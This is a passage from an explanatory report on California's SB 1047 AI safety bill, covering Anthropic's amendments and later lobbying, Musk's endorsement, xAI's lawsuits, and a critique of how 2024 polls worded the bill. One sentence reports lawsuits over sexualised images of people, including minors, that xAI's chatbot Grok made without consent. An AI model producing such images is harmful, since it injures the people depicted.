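Anthropic said the bill had a sound "safety core" surrounded by provisions that drew opposition without preventing catastrophes. On that view, removing those provisions would help the bill pass and make it work better. One example is the uniform pricing rule, which had little to do with catastrophic risk and which both startups and larger companies had complained about. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

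Others thought Anthropic had weakened the bill. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reported for TechCrunch that the state had taken Anthropic's advice and would have less power over AI companies. By contrast, Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers.

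AI companies that supported regulation also faced a more general suspicion. Fortune (2024) described the worry about "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving a few large developers at the expense of their competitors and the public. Anthropic's requests don't fit that worry well, because most of them would have lightened the rules for every covered developer, including its rivals, and the bill already exempted companies that trained smaller models. A simpler suspicion is that Anthropic wanted fewer obligations for itself. That would have served its interests, but it was also consistent with its argument that safety science was immature, and the letters don't show which mattered more.

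The amendments weakened the bill by mostly removing its strongest tool, fines for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. But Anthropic was not the only critic asking for changes, and the Legislature refused several of its demands outright. It is less clear whether the trade was worthwhile. The bill passed the Assembly comfortably, but it might have done so without the amendments. Supporters gave up a good deal to satisfy Anthropic and got a letter that stopped short of asking the governor to sign.

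### "As little as 1-3 years"

Amodei told Newsom that Anthropic's work with experts on biological weapons and cyberattacks pointed to a potential for serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Counting from the letter, that is August 2025 to August 2027.

By late 2026 the part about cyberattacks looked largely right. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents with software originally designed to test defences. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

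But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The report describes serious misuse, but nothing that amounts to critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The bill would have done little about open models too cheap for it to cover.

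Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned at the start of November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin also reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. The same month, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks would be close to the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent, but they would come later than Anthropic's earliest dates. None of this evidence concerns Anthropic's warning about biological weapons.

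Amodei also predicted in the same letter that detailed, prescriptive safety rules might start to make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had settled on best practices. Anthropic therefore expected that serious misuse might become possible before regulators knew exactly what to require. It preferred flexible rules in the meantime, but critics could reasonably see this gap as a reason to give the state more power early.

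### Elon Musk's post

Elon Musk, who had founded xAI in 2023, endorsed the bill on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly vote. He wrote that it was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He added that he had argued for more than 20 years that AI should be regulated like other products that could endanger the public. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* reproduced the post in full. Even with the "probably", Musk went further than Anthropic's letter by saying what he thought California should do.

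Hendrycks was also xAI's safety adviser. Quach (2024) pointed out this connection in Semafor in June, in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, before Musk had taken a public position. Hendrycks later said in TIME that he spoke to Musk about the bill a few days before the post and explained why he thought it mattered. Musk asked to read the text to check that it was fair and could not be abused, and endorsed it the next day. Hendrycks contrasted this with executives who consult lawyers and public relations teams before taking a position.

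Hendrycks had reasons to tell the story flatteringly, since he advised Musk's company and wanted the bill to pass. But the timing makes it plausible that the conversation prompted the post. Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, also guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit. Alexander was more excited about Musk than about any other endorser, because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of Democrats who wanted to hold back progress, and that description didn't easily fit Musk.

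DT Next noted that the bill would have applied to xAI despite Musk's pledge to leave California. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, reported that xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Musk was therefore asking for rules that would cost his own company money, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

Another possible explanation for Musk's endorsement is his rivalry with OpenAI. Musk co-founded the company in 2015, later fell out with Altman and sued it twice. OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047 days earlier, so by endorsing the bill Musk could present himself as the more responsible developer. He may also have thought that safety rules would slow competitors who were ahead of xAI. But the bill gave xAI no special advantage, and newer companies like xAI have less experience writing safety plans.

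These motives are compatible. Musk was concerned about AI before he founded xAI or quarreled with Altman, so rivalry cannot fully explain his endorsement, but it could have made an awkward decision easier.

### Anthropic and state laws since the veto

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, this time asking California to pass the bill. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it.

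Anthropic (2025) said it would rather have federal rules than a "patchwork" of state ones, but that work on powerful AI would continue whether or not Washington reached agreement. SB 53 would legally require practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. The company argued that without such a law, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. SB 53 also set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, the same deadline Anthropic had requested in its first letter on SB 1047.

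Anthropic now described SB 1047 more harshly. It said "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the bill, although a year earlier Amodei had praised the amended version for leaving the details of safety plans to developers. SB 53 also lacked the harder incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes, that he had called essential in his letter to Newsom. He had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 mentioned financial penalties for companies that broke their published commitments, but no new liability for a disaster. The company did want the law to go further in other ways, by requiring more detail about developers' tests and letting regulators update the rules.

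In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Sunil (2026), *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal, The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models.

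In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress. He thought the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could prevent stronger laws later.

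Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not be a company's ideal law, but thought this one still showed what compromise Anthropic would settle for, and found that compromise unacceptable. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

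### xAI's lawsuits against states

Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in employment and other decisions. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers build "the state's preferred views" into their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.

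Colorado's law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so Musk could consistently oppose it and support SB 1047. But xAI also complained that a "patchwork" of state regulation can hamper innovation and deter competition, as Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026) reported. That complaint is harder to reconcile with his support for SB 1047, because it applies to any state AI law. Anthropic had made the same complaint even as it endorsed SB 53, a state law.

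In July 2026 xAI also sued Minnesota over the first state law to ban "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, 2026). Four months later the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, another Musk company, over sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok had made of people, including minors, without their consent (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026).

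## What the opinion polls asked and found

Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 80 per cent in polls taken in 2024. The pollsters described the bill in very different ways, and most were working for one side of the argument.

Two of the co-sponsors paid for polls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports a national survey by the polling company YouGov. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll by Bold Decision. Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision, reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

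The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled most often. It says AI policy needs an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI had run an earlier Californian poll with Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors, published as *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. It began polling on SB 1047 in July 2024 with *SB 1047 Survey*. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* followed in early August, and The American Prospect reported a third poll later that month. In September, AIPI worked with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, on *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

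Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and two other Californian universities ran the last poll in the table, a general election survey that included SB 1047. Neither campaign sponsored it. USC's *Katie Porter early frontrunner for California governor* (2024) summarises the survey.

| Pollster | Sponsor or promoter | Dates in 2024 | Sample and margin of error | Support to oppose |
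|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 | 77% support |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | 59% to 20% |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | 65% to 25% |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.09 | 28% to 46% |
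| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | AIPI | Late August | Statewide | 70% support |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationally, ±3.1 | 78% to 12%; 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | AIPI and Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | 62% to 25% |
| USC and two other universities | Cal State Long Beach's Center for Urban Politics and Policy | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters, ±2.4 | 56.9% to 14.7% |

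### How the questions described the bill

David Binder Research asked voters about a proposal to make California companies test the most powerful new AI systems for safety risks before releasing them. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. The question included no costs or opposing arguments, and few people would object to such a rule without hearing the case against it. Support rose to 82 per cent after voters heard more about the proposal's main provisions.

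YouGov used almost the same description in its poll for Economic Security Project Action and, unsurprisingly, got almost the same answer. The 80 per cent in the sponsor's headline came from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. AIPI included that option when it asked Californians in July about signing the bill, and 52 per cent wanted Newsom to sign, 14 per cent wanted a veto and 34 per cent were not sure.

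Bold Decision's question was slanted the other way, against the bill. Respondents read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, that it could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought it would drive jobs out of California. The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophes. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

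AIPI and Ball wrote their question together. They described the safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, then gave an argument from each side. Opponents feared that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Majorities of Democrats (68 per cent), independents (58 per cent) and Republicans (53 per cent) supported the bill.

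AIPI says the collaboration followed criticism of earlier polls that had found wide support for the bill, but Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, describes it as the supporters' answer to the Chamber's poll. The joint result was close to what AIPI had found on its own. AIPI's July question had also given both sides' arguments, with the supporters' first. The joint question put the opponents' first, and a clear majority still supported the bill.

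The universities' poll is the best outside check. Support was slightly lower, at 56.9 per cent, but opposition was much lower, and more than a quarter of voters took neither side. Christian Grose of USC, who helped run the survey, called the bill "quite popular among California voters".

### The push-poll dispute

The Chamber of Commerce promoted the Bold Decision poll just before the final votes in the Legislature, and Politico's California newsletter reported it. The Chamber did not at first publish the full results. When The American Prospect obtained and printed the question on 28 August, Senator Scott Wiener called it a push poll, a poll worded to lead respondents to one answer. He said it was the most manipulative he had ever seen and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

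Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the penalties developers could face. She had a point about the agency, because the bill still included the Frontier Model Division while Bold Decision was interviewing voters, and the fines could have been large. But the bill applied only to companies that trained a covered model or spent more than $10 million adapting one, and few people would call such a company a small startup. By the time the Chamber was promoting the result, the August amendments had removed the Division and most fines for violations that caused no harm.

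A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that the Chamber's question was "really badly biased", and was surprised that it had produced only 46 per cent opposition. The strategist thought AIPI's question was much fairer, but did not say the same of the polls the co-sponsors had paid for. Binder's question described the proposal far more accurately than the Chamber's did, but it also gave voters only one side's reasons.

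### How much of the difference was chance?

A poll's margin of error shows how far its result might be from the true figure because of who happened to be in the sample. With the usual 95 per cent margin, about 19 samples in 20 should give a result within that distance of the true figure. The margin for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

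Support was 34 points higher in the joint poll than in the Chamber's. The margin of error for that difference is √(3.5² + 3.09²), or about 4.7 points, so the gap is about seven times what chance could plausibly explain. The amendments made between the two polls don't explain it either, because AIPI found 65 per cent support less than a week before Bold Decision found 28 per cent, and the bill was the same in both polls. The wording of the questions is by far the most likely explanation.

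The rise from 59 to 65 per cent in AIPI's own polls may be due to chance. AIPI reported margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin for the difference is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points, which is larger than the rise. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents. In simple random samples of that size, the margins would be about 3.1 points and a six-point rise would be statistically significant. AIPI's margins were probably larger because it had to weight some respondents heavily to make the sample resemble the state.

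Opposition also rose between those two polls, from 20 to 25 per cent, as the undecided share fell from 22 to about 10. Among people who took a side, support slipped from about 75 to 72 per cent. The rise from July to the 70 per cent that AIPI found in late August is harder to attribute to chance, but support was back at 62 per cent in the joint September poll. A majority supported the bill throughout the series, with no clear trend.

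These calculations account only for random sampling error, not for a loaded question or any differences between people who join online survey panels and other voters.

### Did voters reject Anthropic's amendments?

In its early August poll, AIPI asked about several of the changes Anthropic had requested two weeks earlier. According to AIPI, 69 per cent of voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17 per cent wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe. Voters preferred broad whistleblower protections to narrow ones by the same percentages. They also wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division (56 per cent to 16) and opposed letting companies redact their public safety plans (51 per cent to 25). Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood.

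Answers to such technical questions can't show that. AIPI had simplified the choice on enforcement, since Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state act before a catastrophe in some cases. Voters also had little reason to know why anyone would redact a safety plan. A detailed account of a model's dangers, for example, could help someone exploit them.

AIPI's July poll suggests that people answered partly on how each idea sounded. Of those polled, 74 per cent supported requiring "safety measures" for advanced models and 5 per cent opposed it. Only 53 per cent supported the new office that would oversee those measures, and a third were not sure.

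The answers do show that most voters would generally rather prevent a disaster than punish a company afterwards, and that most don't want to leave prevention to the companies. In Binder's poll, 66 per cent did not trust AI developers to focus enough on safety. Legislators could reasonably take that into account when Anthropic asked them to narrow the state's powers. But a poll of the public cannot show whether Anthropic was right that nobody yet knew enough to write good standards.

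### How firm was the support?

Support in the joint poll weakened as AIPI and Ball told people more. After fuller arguments from both sides, 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. The pollsters then named some of the supporters, including Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and the union SEIU, and some of the opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and many AI startups. Agreement with the supporters fell to 48 per cent, and agreement with the opponents rose to 33 per cent.

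Most of that drop came from Democrats. While 68 per cent of them had supported the bill, only 50 per cent sided with its named supporters, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans. Hearing that Musk supported the bill and Pelosi opposed it may have confused the usual party loyalties. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people had no settled view of the bill.

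In the YouGov poll, support for Newsom signing the bill fell from 80 to 72 per cent after respondents heard that it would also create a public computing centre. This was the part of the bill that the poll's sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, cared about most. Among Republicans, support fell from 71 to 59 per cent, according to the sponsor's fuller tables.

Support in AIPI's July poll was also less firm than its publicity implied. Although 59 per cent supported the bill, only 47 per cent wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 47 per cent said a representative's support for it would make no difference to their own vote. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported support among Democrats and independents but left out Republicans, who supported the bill by only 44 per cent to 33. Its claim about tech workers was better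 supported. The detailed results in AIPI (2024) show that they favoured the bill by 64 per cent to 17, though people who work in tech do not necessarily build advanced AI.

The strength of support depended heavily on the question. More than half of Binder's and YouGov's respondents said they "strongly" supported what they had just read about, whereas only 11 per cent of Bold Decision's did. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues. The Latino Community Foundation (2024), which supported SB 1047, found the same when it polled 902 Latino voters in California, who named the cost of living, housing and jobs as the country's top problems. Even so, 75 per cent of them supported the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

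The polls are poor evidence of what voters knew about SB 1047. AIPI asked 15 questions in July, but not whether respondents had already heard of the bill. In Bold Decision's poll, 87 per cent had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but people can easily have heard about AI without knowing about a bill in the state legislature.

None of the pollsters measured approval of the final text. Binder interviewed voters in May, three months before the August amendments, and described a proposal in general terms. In September, Economic Security Project Action still cited the result as 77 per cent of Californian voters "favoring the bill". AIPI's first two polls and the Chamber's also came before the amendments. The joint poll described the amended bill, including its new board, but only in a few lines. It is good evidence that most voters across parties liked the idea once they had heard a fair summary.

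### Polls since the veto

The closest later survey from a non-partisan body is by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) questioned 1,601 Californian adults through YouGov in June and July 2025. It found that 77 per cent agreed that government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, which was close to the central idea of SB 1047. Binder had found the same percentage a year earlier, also using a statement that gave no opposing argument.

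Californians were less united when asked to weigh safety against innovation. Just over half strongly agreed that safety should come first, including 60 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans. Whistleblower protection had wider support, at 79 per cent, though the question covered only employees who report illegal uses of AI, and SB 1047's protection was broader. A public computing cluster like CalCompute again had less support, at 45 per cent.

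The survey also shows that little of this support depended on the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Only 38 per cent named AI's use in chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries, compared with 72 per cent for privacy and 65 per cent for spam and fraud. Loss of human control over AI worried 56 per cent. Klaus and colleagues could not tell whether people had considered the weapons risk and judged it less pressing, or had heard less about it.

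By then a fight had begun over whether states should regulate AI at all. In 2024, Bold Decision's respondents had preferred federal policy to state policy by 51 per cent to 25. In that year's joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 per cent wanted to leave AI to the federal government regardless. These results are compatible, since a voter can prefer a federal law and still want California to act if Congress does not.

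Most of the newer polling on that question comes from campaigners. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* was published by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that wanted Congress to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, polled the districts of two members of Congress who had proposed limits on state AI laws. In the Californian district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican, 56 per cent of 866 likely voters opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic risk, according to the group's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). In the Massachusetts district of Lori Trahan, a Democrat, 63 per cent of 637 did. The group was fighting the proposal, and "weaken" was its own word for the proposal's effect.

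Emerson College asked 1,000 likely California voters about jobs and data centres in a poll that was not tied to any AI bill. The Dallas Express' *AI Job Losses Loom Large for 63% of Voters* reports that 63 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, and that voters opposed building data centres near them by 47 per cent to 24. These worries are closer to those that led the actors' union to support SB 1047 than to the catastrophic harm the bill was written to prevent.
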